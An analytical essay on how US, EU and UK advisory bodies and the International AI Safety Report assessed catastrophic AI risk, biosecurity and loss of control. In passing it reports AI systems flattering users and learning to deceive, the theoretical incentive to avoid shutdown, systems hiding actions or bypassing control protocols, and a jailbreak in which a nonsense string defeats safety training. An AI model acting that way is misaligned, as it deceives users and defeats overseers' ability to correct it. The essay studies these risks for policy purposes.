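PCAST published the report on 29 April 2024 and presented it as the answer to the president's charge (PCAST 2024). It describes how AI can speed up scientific work such as finding new materials and drugs, designing chips, modelling the climate and simulating the early universe. The council mainly asked for money and computing power for a shared national facility, the National AI Research Resource, so that university scientists could use the kind of tools that large companies have.

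One paragraph of the executive summary covers the limitations of AI: wrong or misleading results, bias, poor access to good data, threats to privacy and intellectual property, energy use, and the risk that "bad or nefarious actors" will use AI tools for malicious purposes. Only the last could include a catastrophe, and the summary does not specify those purposes. None of the five recommendations is about preventing mass casualties or keeping control of an AI system. The fourth comes nearest, because it would have federally funded researchers plan for AI-related risks, but the risks PCAST named there were inaccurate, biased, harmful or irreproducible findings.

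PCAST addressed biological risk in a footnote. It wanted to open up AI tools to smaller institutions and even members of the public, but it made an exception for research that could serve both good and harmful ends. Its example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. PCAST wrote that wider public access to AI-assisted advances of that kind was "not necessarily desirable" and would need more regulation and oversight. This position is sensible, and in taking it PCAST conceded that AI could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The footnote does not discuss how much help AI gives, who might want it or how many people could die.

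When PCAST did weigh risks against benefits, it concluded that "the greater risk would be not seizing the opportunity." It thought the scientific benefits could outweigh the risks if people used AI responsibly, supervised it and checked its results. It also argued that America's competitors would develop the technology anyway, so the best protection was to lead in setting norms.

The argument works for the risks PCAST had been discussing. If a chemist uses an unreliable model, other chemists will eventually find the mistake, and they will find it sooner in a country with good laboratories. The argument is weaker for a released pathogen, because good norms in American laboratories do little to stop someone who ignores them, and the release can't be undone.

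The council's assumptions about AI capability also made loss of control seem unlikely. It put the use of generative AI to replace people fully in real work "largely in the realm of the far future", and it expected expert supervision of automated laboratories to remain essential for decades. If AI only assists, a person is always there to notice when something goes wrong. PCAST was describing how it wanted AI to be used as much as predicting how it would be used. The prediction has held up poorly, at least in software, as the METR figures in GO-Science's 2026 report show.

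### An hour on Zoom

The council discussed the report at an hour-long public meeting, held online on 23 April 2024. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), are a useful check on whether the drafting had removed larger worries that members held privately. They contain no discussion of existential risk. The word "catastrophe" occurs only in the phrase "catastrophe modeling", which means forecasting the damage from storms, floods and other disasters, and which was discussed as a use for AI.

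Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and one of the co-chairs, came close to the subject when she asked how open-source resources could also be secure. Laura Greene replied that the problem still needed work, Dally explained that developers can sign a model cryptographically so that users know nobody has altered it, and Terence Tao talked about protecting the privacy of training data. All three answers concern the safety of honest users, whereas a security official might have taken the question to be about who could download a dangerous model.

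Horvitz himself raised biosecurity, telling members that OSTP, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would be considering new screening tools for DNA synthesis, the making of DNA to order. So at least one member knew about the danger and which government bodies were handling it. Nobody followed up on his remark. The next speaker asked about standards for high-quality datasets, and the council accepted the report unanimously at the end of the discussion.

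PCAST's silence on catastrophic AI risk is poor evidence that America's leading scientists thought the risk was negligible. The president had asked the council about a different subject, and its members knew that other people were working on catastrophic risk.

### NAIAC hears three witnesses

NAIAC had more freedom. Its founding law requires it to advise on progress towards artificial general intelligence, among other topics, and it organised its own hearings. Between June 2023 and April 2024 it held 15 briefings with outside speakers, on subjects including civil rights, labour, copyright and Latin America. Its 23 members came from universities, campaign groups, a trade union federation and companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM. They included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

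On 3 August 2023 the committee heard Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known computer scientists to have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. The session was titled "Harnessing AI for the Benefit of Humanity", according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024).

In October, NAIAC published a short set of findings from the hearing, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023). It addressed catastrophe in the third finding, where it wrote that potential threats "can entail catastrophic risks" and listed four.

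| Risk | How NAIAC described it | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled growth | AI acts unpredictably, in ways its developers do not fully understand | A Forbes Advisor page of AI statistics |
| Destabilisation of democracy | Election meddling, misinformation, manipulation of voters | An article on the OECD's forum |
| National security threats | Attackers trick AI systems; armies and others use AI in warfare, cyber-attacks and bioweapons | A Pentagon news item about a new AI security centre |
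| Manipulation and polarisation | Social media systems chase engagement and divide people | A Stanford article on AI and political persuasion |

NAIAC's table gives a full row to a social media company that makes its users angrier with one another, but only one word, in the third row, to bioweapons. NAIAC never defined "catastrophic", so a reader cannot tell whether it thought the four risks were comparable in scale or had put everything large under one heading. It partly acknowledged the problem, noting that opinions differed on whether these risks were catastrophic at all and that many were ordinary AI harms "taken to their extreme".

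The committee's source for uncontrolled growth is a Forbes Advisor page titled "24 Top AI Statistics And Trends In 2023". The link opens the page at a sentence that begins "AI is expected to see", which looks very much like a forecast of growth in the AI market. A drafter may have searched for support for the word "growth" and found a source about a different kind of growth. The page is not evidence that AI systems might act in ways their developers cannot understand or control.

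NAIAC had better sources available. Elsewhere in the same findings, it cites written testimony that Bengio and Russell gave to the Senate in July 2023, about a week before they appeared at NAIAC's own hearing. It uses Bengio's testimony to support investment in research and Russell's to support international cooperation, but cites a consumer finance website for the one risk that both men were known for warning about.

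NAIAC stated the danger more clearly under the first finding, outside the section on catastrophe, where it warned that increasingly sophisticated systems "may devise means to bypass the very protocols" meant to limit them. This describes loss of control, or the beginning of one. The footnote cites a *New York Times* article, "Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots", in which researchers got round the safeguards. That shows people can bypass the safeguards, but not that a system will do so on its own.

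The experts' proposed remedies were more specific than the stated risks. They included "kill switches" for rogue AI systems, a ban on AI designed to harm people, compulsory licences for some systems, and secure hardware. The experts also wanted classified research into countermeasures against malicious users and against accidental losses of control that threaten national security. Judging by these proposals, they had probably been describing an AI system that nobody can stop, though the finding on catastrophic risk is less explicit.

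NAIAC's main reservation, printed in bold in a closing section on context, was that experts disagreed about the types of risk, when the longer-term ones might arrive, how likely they were and whether any was existential. NAIAC mentioned superintelligent AI that acts against human values as a possible long-term risk, alongside concentrated power and autonomous weapons. It therefore hedged on both loss of control and bioweapons.

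NAIAC's own summary of the finding, in its year-two report of May 2024, was vaguer still. It described the finding as covering "catastrophic risks like destabilization of democracy" and dropped the references to bioweapons and uncontrolled growth. An official who read only the summary would have concluded that the committee feared damage to democracy.

### Two sentences on existential risk

In the same month as the findings, the committee issued a separate two-sentence statement, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). It says that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out opportunities that benefit society.

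Both sentences are about where attention should go and contain no view about the probability, timing or mechanism of a catastrophe, so a reader could agree with them and still think that AI has a substantial chance of ending civilisation. NAIAC did not add that arguments about existing risks should not detract from work on existential ones, though the same principle would imply this if it thought both deserved attention.

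GO-Science recorded the same worry about distraction that month, along with the opposing case, and argued that work on present and future risks partly overlaps. NAIAC gave no argument, and no evidence that attention to existential risk was displacing other work. Someone could have checked this by looking at budgets or the committee's own calendar. Of the committee's 15 briefings, one had featured prominent advocates of the existential view, and the first three had been about civil rights.

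At least one group was pressing the committee from the other side. On 18 October 2023 Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned to reduce catastrophic risks, sent it a comment, *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023). Larsen based his concern on what AI systems might do within the next three to ten years, and noted that progress towards artificial general intelligence was part of the committee's legal remit. NAIAC held a public meeting the next day. Its two-sentence statement mentions neither the comment nor the law.

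### A second hearing and a different answer

NAIAC came back to the subject in 2024, holding two panels on AI safety with 15 witnesses on 5 March and publishing *AI Safety* in May. The new findings are better in almost every technical respect. Most claims have a footnote to a named witness or a research paper, so a reader can see who believed what.

The committee's central claim was that "AI safety is expansive", covering simple systems as well as advanced ones, and present harms such as discrimination as well as future ones. NAIAC took this view from older fields of engineering, citing the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster, where weak organisations and bad decisions mattered as much as faulty equipment. A laboratory test therefore cannot show that a model is safe, because much depends on who uses it, for what purpose,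 and who monitors its use. For example, a model that drafts persuasive emails harmlessly for a marketing department could also help a fraudster.

NAIAC addressed catastrophic risk more clearly here than in 2023, and no longer listed elections among the catastrophes. It described chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as something the safety community anticipates, and cited the survey of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that GO-Science had used. It noted the debate about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what a person could already do with a search engine and a library. It also accepted that preparing for catastrophic risks was part of AI safety.

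The committee wrote that the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks "is, for now, largely speculative". In a footnote, it named two witnesses, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic who had also reviewed the British discussion paper. Neither Bengio nor Russell was among the 15 people who appeared in March.

The committee heard from two prominent believers in catastrophic risk in August 2023 and found that such risks exist. Seven months later, it heard from a panel that included prominent sceptics and found the evidence speculative. Both findings can be true, since a risk can be real while the evidence for it is thin, but the committee did not compare them. The 2024 document also did not explain how the committee had treated the previous year's testimony.

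The AI Futures working group ran the 2023 hearing, while the working group on safety, trust and rights drafted the 2024 findings. The latter group's six named contributors included people from Salesforce, IBM, Microsoft and the research institute Data & Society, but not Clark. A quorum of the whole committee approved the text. Either the choice of witnesses or the choice of drafters could explain the change, and the documents don't contain enough information to separate the two.

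NAIAC applied the word "speculative" to the whole category of catastrophic risk. In May 2024 that was a fair description of the evidence for loss of control, which consisted mostly of theoretical argument and a few experiments on models that could do little harm. It was already less fair for biological misuse, where researchers could at least test how well a model answered questions about pathogens.

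NAIAC's next recommendations did not quite follow from its view that the evidence on catastrophic risks was speculative. It called for substantial federal funding for empirical research into AI safety, which could improve that evidence, but it singled out a lack of sociotechnical testing, meaning studies of how people and institutions actually use AI. It cited a review in which 86% of generative AI evaluations tested what systems can do, and argued that the balance should shift toward sociotechnical testing. That may well have been right for hiring software or medical chatbots, but NAIAC offered no particular way to make the evidence on catastrophic risks less speculative.

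NAIAC said almost nothing about loss of control in its 2024 findings, which no longer included the unstoppable AI implied by the 2023 mention of kill switches. It mentioned alignment, which it defined as making a system's outputs match its designers' intent, and reported that researchers had found it hard to measure. It did not describe what might happen if alignment failed in a powerful system. Coverage of bioweapons grew from one word in 2023 to a paragraph with sources, but NAIAC still did not assess the risk.

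NAIAC's general approach suited some harms better than others. In November 2023, between the two hearings, it proposed a pilot scheme for reporting "adverse events", in which developers and users would tell the government when an AI system caused harm. The scheme would be very good at finding a faulty diagnostic tool, because such a tool makes many small mistakes and reporting each one helps prevent later ones. It would help less with a one-off catastrophe, unless people had reported near misses beforehand.

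### The two science advisers

Prabhakar directed OSTP for Biden and co-chaired PCAST, so she was responsible for both the council that did not address catastrophic risk and the office that was handling part of it. According to PCAST's minutes, when she introduced the report on 23 April 2024 she described the October order as a way to manage AI's risks and prepare for its benefits, and did not mention catastrophe.

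Her office, OSTP, took a more direct step on 29 April, the day PCAST published its report. It issued a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA, as the executive order required. An AI model might help someone design a pathogen, but that person would still need the genetic material, and the easiest way to get it is to order it from a company. Under the framework, suppliers compare the sequences customers request with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customers are. Scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that did so.

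Horvitz had raised this issue six days earlier. OSTP did not need to estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack was before it acted, because screening costs little compared with a pandemic and also guards against people who never use AI. An office that issues rules can treat a scenario as serious enough to act on without publishing an assessment of it, so someone who reads only advisory reports would miss that judgment.

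Michael Kratsios became science adviser and director of OSTP in 2025. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, is his most important statement on the subject. He signed it with David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology, and Kratsios was open about those priorities.

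The plan nevertheless warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyber-attacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It calls for the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for these risks. It also goes further than Prabhakar's framework on DNA in one respect. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce the rule instead of relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves. OSTP would also bring companies together to share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one supplier could not simply try the next.

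The plan is much more reserved about loss of control. It acknowledges that developers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems. The reason it gives is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake. A researcher worried about losing control of AI would want much the same programme for a different reason. But the plan has no scenario in which people fail to regain control, so Kratsios acknowledged weapons as a serious possibility and left loss of control implicit.

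In September 2025 Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position fits the plan's competitive approach and leaves less room for the international cooperation that GO-Science had thought oversight would need.

Despite their different politics, the two advisers both backed practical measures against biological weapons, and neither published a view on the probability of a catastrophe.

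### What became of the councils

Neither American council kept its 2024 form for long after the Biden administration ended. Trump's order of January 2025 replaced PCAST with a new council co-chaired by the science adviser and the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The previous council's 2024 AI report gave advice on how to use AI in research.

NAIAC's official page lists no forthcoming meetings, but the law that created the committee is still in force. The committee published its most considered view of catastrophic risk in May 2024, based on the evidence available then.

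### Two European bodies with different questions

The European Union, by comparison, gave the two questions to separate bodies. One was the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a small panel of eminent scientists that answers questions from the European Commission. The Commission asked it how to accelerate the responsible uptake of AI in science, and in April 2024 the group published its opinion, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*.

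PCAST published its report in the same month, in answer to nearly the same question, and reached similar conclusions. It wanted a national research resource, while the European advisers wanted a distributed European institute that would give scientists computing power, data and training. Both groups worried that university researchers would fall behind large companies, and both wanted researchers to use AI responsibly. Both had been asked how to spread AI through science, and both answered with plans for doing so. Because the two councils had different members and worked in different political systems, their agreement is better evidence that the question influenced the answers than either report would be alone.

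Catastrophic risk is much more central to the work of the EU's other body. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable Union-wide risk, or that it belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class, models with systemic risk.

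The Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most powerful models and by how widely their effects could spread. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in an explanatory recital include models that make it easier to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", disinformation and harmful bias. The list is about as mixed as NAIAC's in 2023, but it refers to loss of control far more plainly.

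Grouping different risks together also does less damage here, because an expert who sends an alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts about a particular model. If panel members thought that a company's new system could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they would have to explain why. The Commission could then demand documents from the company and evaluate the model itself. If it found a serious risk, it could require the company to reduce the danger, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. NAIAC could put election meddling and bioweapons in one finding because the finding would not lead to action on either.

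The Commission may act on an alert from the panel, but the Act does not oblige it to. The panel has no laboratory, and its members must ask the Commission to request any information they need from a company. Alerts are designed for one model at a time, so they are better suited to flagging a model with a dangerous capability than the gradual overreliance GO-Science described.

The Commission provided in March 2025 for up to 60 experts on the panel and invited applications that summer. The Act requires members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. This would exclude Dally, Su and Horvitz, who could advise an American president on AI while working for companies that profited from it. The rule removes an obvious conflict of interest but also keeps out some of the people who know most about unreleased models, which is presumably one reason the Act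 lets the panel ask for information.

The articles on alerts and on the Commission's investigative powers began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so the European panel could not have issued a formal alert about any model released from 2023 to 2025 while that model was new.

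## Parliamentary inquiries in the United Kingdom

A select committee of the British Parliament gathers evidence by questioning people in public, and it publishes the transcripts and written submissions. Its members are MPs or peers from several parties, and most are not scientists. By convention, the government answers the committee's report in writing, which ministers did not have to do for GO-Science's paper.

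Two committees took evidence on AI in 2023, and each heard from people who thought it might end civilisation. Members can ask follow-up questions at hearings, which helps them learn how an expert reasons and sometimes reveals what an official cannot answer. But hearings are a poor way to estimate a probability, because the committee chooses its witnesses and a majority view may reflect only who was invited. Two witnesses may also mean different events in different decades when they talk about "risk".

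### The Commons and its twelve challenges

The House of Commons committee responsible for science began its AI inquiry on 20 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023), came out on 31 August 2023 and set out twelve challenges for governance, including bias, privacy and copyright. The last was the "existential" challenge, which Cozier (2023) featured in the headline *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*. The MPs said that if AI might be a major threat to human life, as some people believed, governance should protect national security.

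In January 2023, Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The MPs named this danger but did not estimate it or decide whether it was real. The IPKat's *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023) quotes the committee's warning against viewing AI as "a form of magic" or as a way of creating sentient machines that improve themselves. That warning does not really answer Cohen, since a system would not have to be sentient to pursue a badly chosen goal.

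The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee returned to the twelve challenges of AI governance from its interim report in its final report of 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. It addressed its recommendations to the next government (Lewis Silkin, 2024).

### Three sizes of risk in the Lords

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, draws on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised the committee. It examined how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, might develop over three years, and used the National Risk Register's impact scale to define "catastrophic" numerically.

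| Category | Scale of harm | The committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risk | Minor to moderate: at most 200 deaths, or losses in the hundreds of millions of pounds | The "most immediate security risks over the next three years" |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, or losses in the tens of billions | "not likely within three years, though this cannot be ruled out" |
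| Existential risk | "a global threat to human life" | "almost certain" not to happen within three years, and "highly likely not within the next decade" |

This improved on GO-Science, which had given no time period for existential risk, and on NAIAC, which had listed catastrophic risks without defining them. The register's scale still leaves some gaps. It classes an attack that kills 500 people as "significant", but the committee assigned no AI risk to that band. The peers also defined catastrophe inconsistently, as deaths "and/or" financial damage in the body of the report but as deaths "and" financial damage in the conclusion. A cyber-attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would count only under the first wording.

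The near-term risks the committee identified were cyber-attacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation. It expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper before they made new ones possible. It gave a reasonable worst case for each risk. For disinformation, this was interference that left the country disputing the validity of an election result for years. For terrorism, it was a rise in attacks traceable to AI-written propaganda or weapons instructions. For comparison, the committee noted that terrorists had killed 93 people in England and Wales between 2003 and 2021.

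For catastrophe, they described three routes:

- A model helps someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited research by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues in which language models identified pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explained how to engineer them and suggested suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
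- AI agents carry out advanced cyber-attacks with little supervision, perhaps copying and improving themselves. Research suggested that such agents did not yet exist, though developers were making progress on the components.
- Operators connect a model to the power or water supply, or to military planning, and it suddenly fails. Engineers might struggle to repair it because they cannot see how it reaches its answers.

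The peers described the steps and gave a scale, a period and a rough likelihood, so they accepted these scenarios. The likelihood is the weakest part, because they wrote only that most of their evidence suggested such risks were less likely within three years. They cited two questions from a hearing and written submissions from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the science department. Three of those five submissions came from companies that build the models, and the committee had warned that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk.

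The two questions are also an odd source. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of 19 September 2023, shows that they were about extinction and that neither witness estimated the chance of a thousand deaths by 2027. Baroness Harding turned to the coming one to three years only in the next question. The answers to that question were mainly about fraud, disinformation and unreliable products, although Stuart Russell mentioned that some American security officials were worried about biological weapons.

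### The question the chief scientist could not answer

Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, appeared on 28 November 2023. She praised both October papers. She described the department's as "a sort of call to arms" and her own office's as "a piece of honest brokerage".

Baroness Fraser then asked whether Britain had credible warning indicators for AI, like those it has for pandemics. McLean replied that there could be none yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023, that day's transcript). This is probably the most useful thing anyone told either inquiry. She could spell out in detail what would have to happen for the previous day's case of swine flu to become a pandemic, but no one had done the equivalent for the more catastrophic AI risks.

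An indicator is useful only to someone who knows what it leads to. Health officials worry when a new flu strain passes from one person to another because they know which steps come next. GO-Science listed worrying capabilities but did not explain how much of each would matter or in what order they might appear. McLean expected the AI Safety Institute to supply better descriptions, and experiments that other scientists could repeat. She added that the field did not yet have a tradition of reproducibility.

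Her answer also weakens the committee's forecast. If nobody knows what signs would precede a catastrophe, the absence of warning signs is little reason to think a catastrophe is more than three years away. The peers partly recognised this problem, calling the lack of indicators an "intelligence blind spot", but they also wrote that there was "no cause for panic".

Other witnesses explained why AI lacked the usual engineering safeguards. John McDermid, who had also reviewed the department's discussion paper, said that designers of aviation software build in ways to detect faults so that engineers can fix a failure quickly. He did not think such analysis was yet possible for language models. Russell compared AI with nuclear power, where a regulator can ask for proof that a design will fail no more than once in ten million years. He thought AI developers could not even guarantee that a model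 would not copy itself. His group had found that putting an unintelligible string of characters before a forbidden question could bypass a model's safety training.

### "Exaggerated"

On 19 September, the peers heard two opposing answers on existential risk. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, saw no strong existential risk from these models. He did not think they called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

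Russell, who had briefed NAIAC seven weeks earlier, did not completely disagree about the models of the day. He thought they were a piece of the puzzle and that the largest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. A program that plays the board game Go can look 60 or more moves ahead, but for a robot that sends its motors a thousand commands a second, 60 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan in layers, deciding to attend a meeting and leaving until later which foot to move first. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Russell was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that there were more than 20.

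The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted the 20-year figure but not the five-year one. Besides these two witnesses, it cited surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute who considered existing capabilities "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would need, and a Microsoft director who expected AI safety to mature. The survey figure gives the ten-year judgement some support. If an AI system must at least match people before it can overpower them, the chance of disaster by 2035 should be below 10%.

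Russell also described how AI could lead to nuclear war without a superintelligence. AI systems talk to hundreds of millions of people, and might gradually make western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. The committee's basic scenario does not cover this possibility because it starts with "hyper intelligent AI".

The committee's wording is also inconsistent on the government's probability yardstick. The peers called the likelihood of existential risk "non-zero" and a "remote chance", which means 0–5%. They also said a catastrophe was "highly likely not" to occur within a decade. "Highly likely" means 80–90%, which leaves a 10–20% chance that it will occur, and the chance within a decade can't be higher than the chance overall. Like GO-Science, the committee was presumably not thinking of the percentages.

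As with GO-Science, the summary of the Lords report is blunter than the text. According to the summary, concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". In the section on existential risk, the peers never called the concerns exaggerated. They hoped that the concerns would decline as people understood the technology better, and they accepted that the government had "a duty to monitor all eventualities".

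Part of the evidence is now out of date. The judgement relied on Russell's point that the models could not carry out long plans, but GO-Science's 2026 report records that leading models have since become far better at long software tasks. This does not prove the ten-year forecast wrong, because software is much tidier than the real-world planning Russell meant. Still, a committee asking him the same question now would have to start from a different view of what the models can do.

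### Too much attention to safety?

The committee's best-known criticism was that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more attention to commercial opportunities, university research and near-term harms. McLean had already heard this complaint at her hearing and understood it, since her part of government had spent much of the summer preparing for the Bletchley summit. She maintained that officials were balancing immediate harms, longer-term dangers and opportunities.

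The peers argued, mostly on economic grounds, that a country known only for safety would lack the commercial weight to influence international rules. They still wanted the AI Safety Institute to do more work on catastrophic risk "as an immediate priority". They also wanted compulsory tests for high-risk models, because relying on a few companies' voluntary commitments "would be naïve".

### What ministers replied

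Michelle Donelan (2024), then science secretary, replied on 17 April. Her department promised to respond to "each of the Committee's recommendations" but gave a single response to all 14 findings and recommendations on risk.

| What the committee asked for | What the government replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment by the AI Safety Institute of "engineering pathways to catastrophic risk" and of warning indicators, followed by plans for mitigation | The institute was learning to test models, and Yoshua Bengio's international report would summarise the research; nothing on pathways or indicators | Deflected |
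| Options for encouraging developers to build systems that are safe by design | The Home Office was promoting "safety-by-design" in its work on crime | Deflected |
| A published AI risk register, aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment | A new team was developing one that would cover catastrophic risks and be consistent with the assessment; no promise to publish it | Partly accepted |
| Ways to track open models after release, and a review of when publishing them is safe | There was "a balance to strike", and officials were talking to open-source developers | Deflected |
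| Compulsory safety tests for high-risk models | "some binding measures will ultimately be required in the future" | Accepted in principle, postponed |

Ministers did not refuse any of these outright. A refusal would have been more informative because they would have had to give a reason, such as that McLean was right and the institute did not know enough to write the assessment. In their reply, they also dropped the committee's threshold of 1,000 deaths and described catastrophic risks as those that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts", which is much harder to check. They listed loss of control among the subjects the institute would test for, but did not say whether they thought concerns about existential risk were exaggerated.

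The government had been similarly reticent while the committee was gathering evidence. When the committee asked whether the government was expanding its defences against the near-term risks, the government listed the work under way but declined to give details about any expansion.

Baroness Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, replied on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee's assessment of the stakes. A second letter from Donelan (2024), dated 16 May, addressed the committee's further questions on copyright, competition and research funding but did not mention warning indicators. Parliamentary committees can establish through questioning that an official has no answer, but they cannot require anyone to find one.

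Labour won the election that July. When the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, Lord Vallance, McLean's predecessor as chief scientific adviser, replied as minister. The new government answered the Commons committee on 10 January 2025 and went further than Donelan had. According to Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and planned to consult shortly on a law for the few organisations developing the most powerful systems. It also promised to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes that change as meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers, so it would not by itself have provided the compulsory tests the Lords had asked for.

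## International reviews of the scientific literature

When the Lords asked for an assessment of how AI might lead to catastrophe, Michelle Donelan referred them to the research review that Yoshua Bengio was leading. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out a month after her reply. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

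A literature review gathers the published research on a question, weighs its quality and sets out what the studies together support. Readers can trace each claim to a study and check it, which they could not do with GO-Science's unnamed "many experts". However, reviewers do no experiments and can report only what other researchers have found. If nobody has tested whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a virus, they can only note that the evidence is missing.

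### Who writes the report, and who can object

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support the review, as did the EU and the UN. Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, and senior advisers and a panel nominated by governments comment on the drafts. The British AI Safety Institute supplied much of the secretariat, but Bengio wrote that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". Governments have less power over the review than they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where their delegates approve the summary line by line.

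Some of the nominees were civil servants. The American nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. Britain's nominee for the interim report was Angela McLean, who had told the Lords six months earlier that nobody could yet describe the path from current AI to a catastrophe.

The two full editions, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), kept this basic structure but changed who took part.

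| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Who nominated the panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| AI companies | Excluded | Reviewed the text | Reviewed the text |
| Printed dissent | Two notes, both from Ireland | No section for it | No section for it |

The country missing from the 2026 list is the United States.

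Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent advances and published some of the research on risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the January 2025 edition. OpenAI joined them for the next one.

For the interim report, Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus among the panel, and members who still disagreed could have their views printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland used this option. He found the tone "excessively negative" and thought it might suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights. The contents pages of the later editions list no section for differing views, perhaps because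 nobody objected strongly enough or because members no longer had the option. Readers can no longer see which members disagreed with what.

In the second full edition, Bengio and colleagues moved away from Seoighe's other request by narrowing the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cut the number of risks with their own section from 13 to 8, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment but keeping biological weapons and loss of control. They left the broader questions to others, including a new UN panel.

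None of the editions recommends specific policies, but Bengio and his team in effect asked for funding in the interim report's conclusion. They wrote that "the precautionary principle" implied an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

### Loss of control in three editions

In May 2024, Bengio's team defined loss of control as a future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. They found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this. Some experts thought losing control of future systems was implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw "low-likelihood risks" severe enough to deserve attention. The team thought this disagreement would be difficult to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood.

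Much of the evidence was mathematical. Models of idealised agents suggest that many different goals would give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish its task afterwards. But most of these models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals a system learns. There was less evidence from real systems. Chatbots changed their stated opinions to match a user's, which earned them approval regardless of the truth, and in a few case studies AI systems had learned to create false beliefs in others. The team warned twice that expert opinion cannot replace research.

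The January 2025 version is much more thorough. Bengio's team separated "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems too fast or opaque to supervise, from "active" loss of control, in which a system hides what it is doing or resists shutdown. GO-Science had made a similar distinction when it wrote that a model might be "given or gain" control. Bengio's team concentrated on the active kind, which it said requires a system both to have the capabilities to undermine control and to use them.

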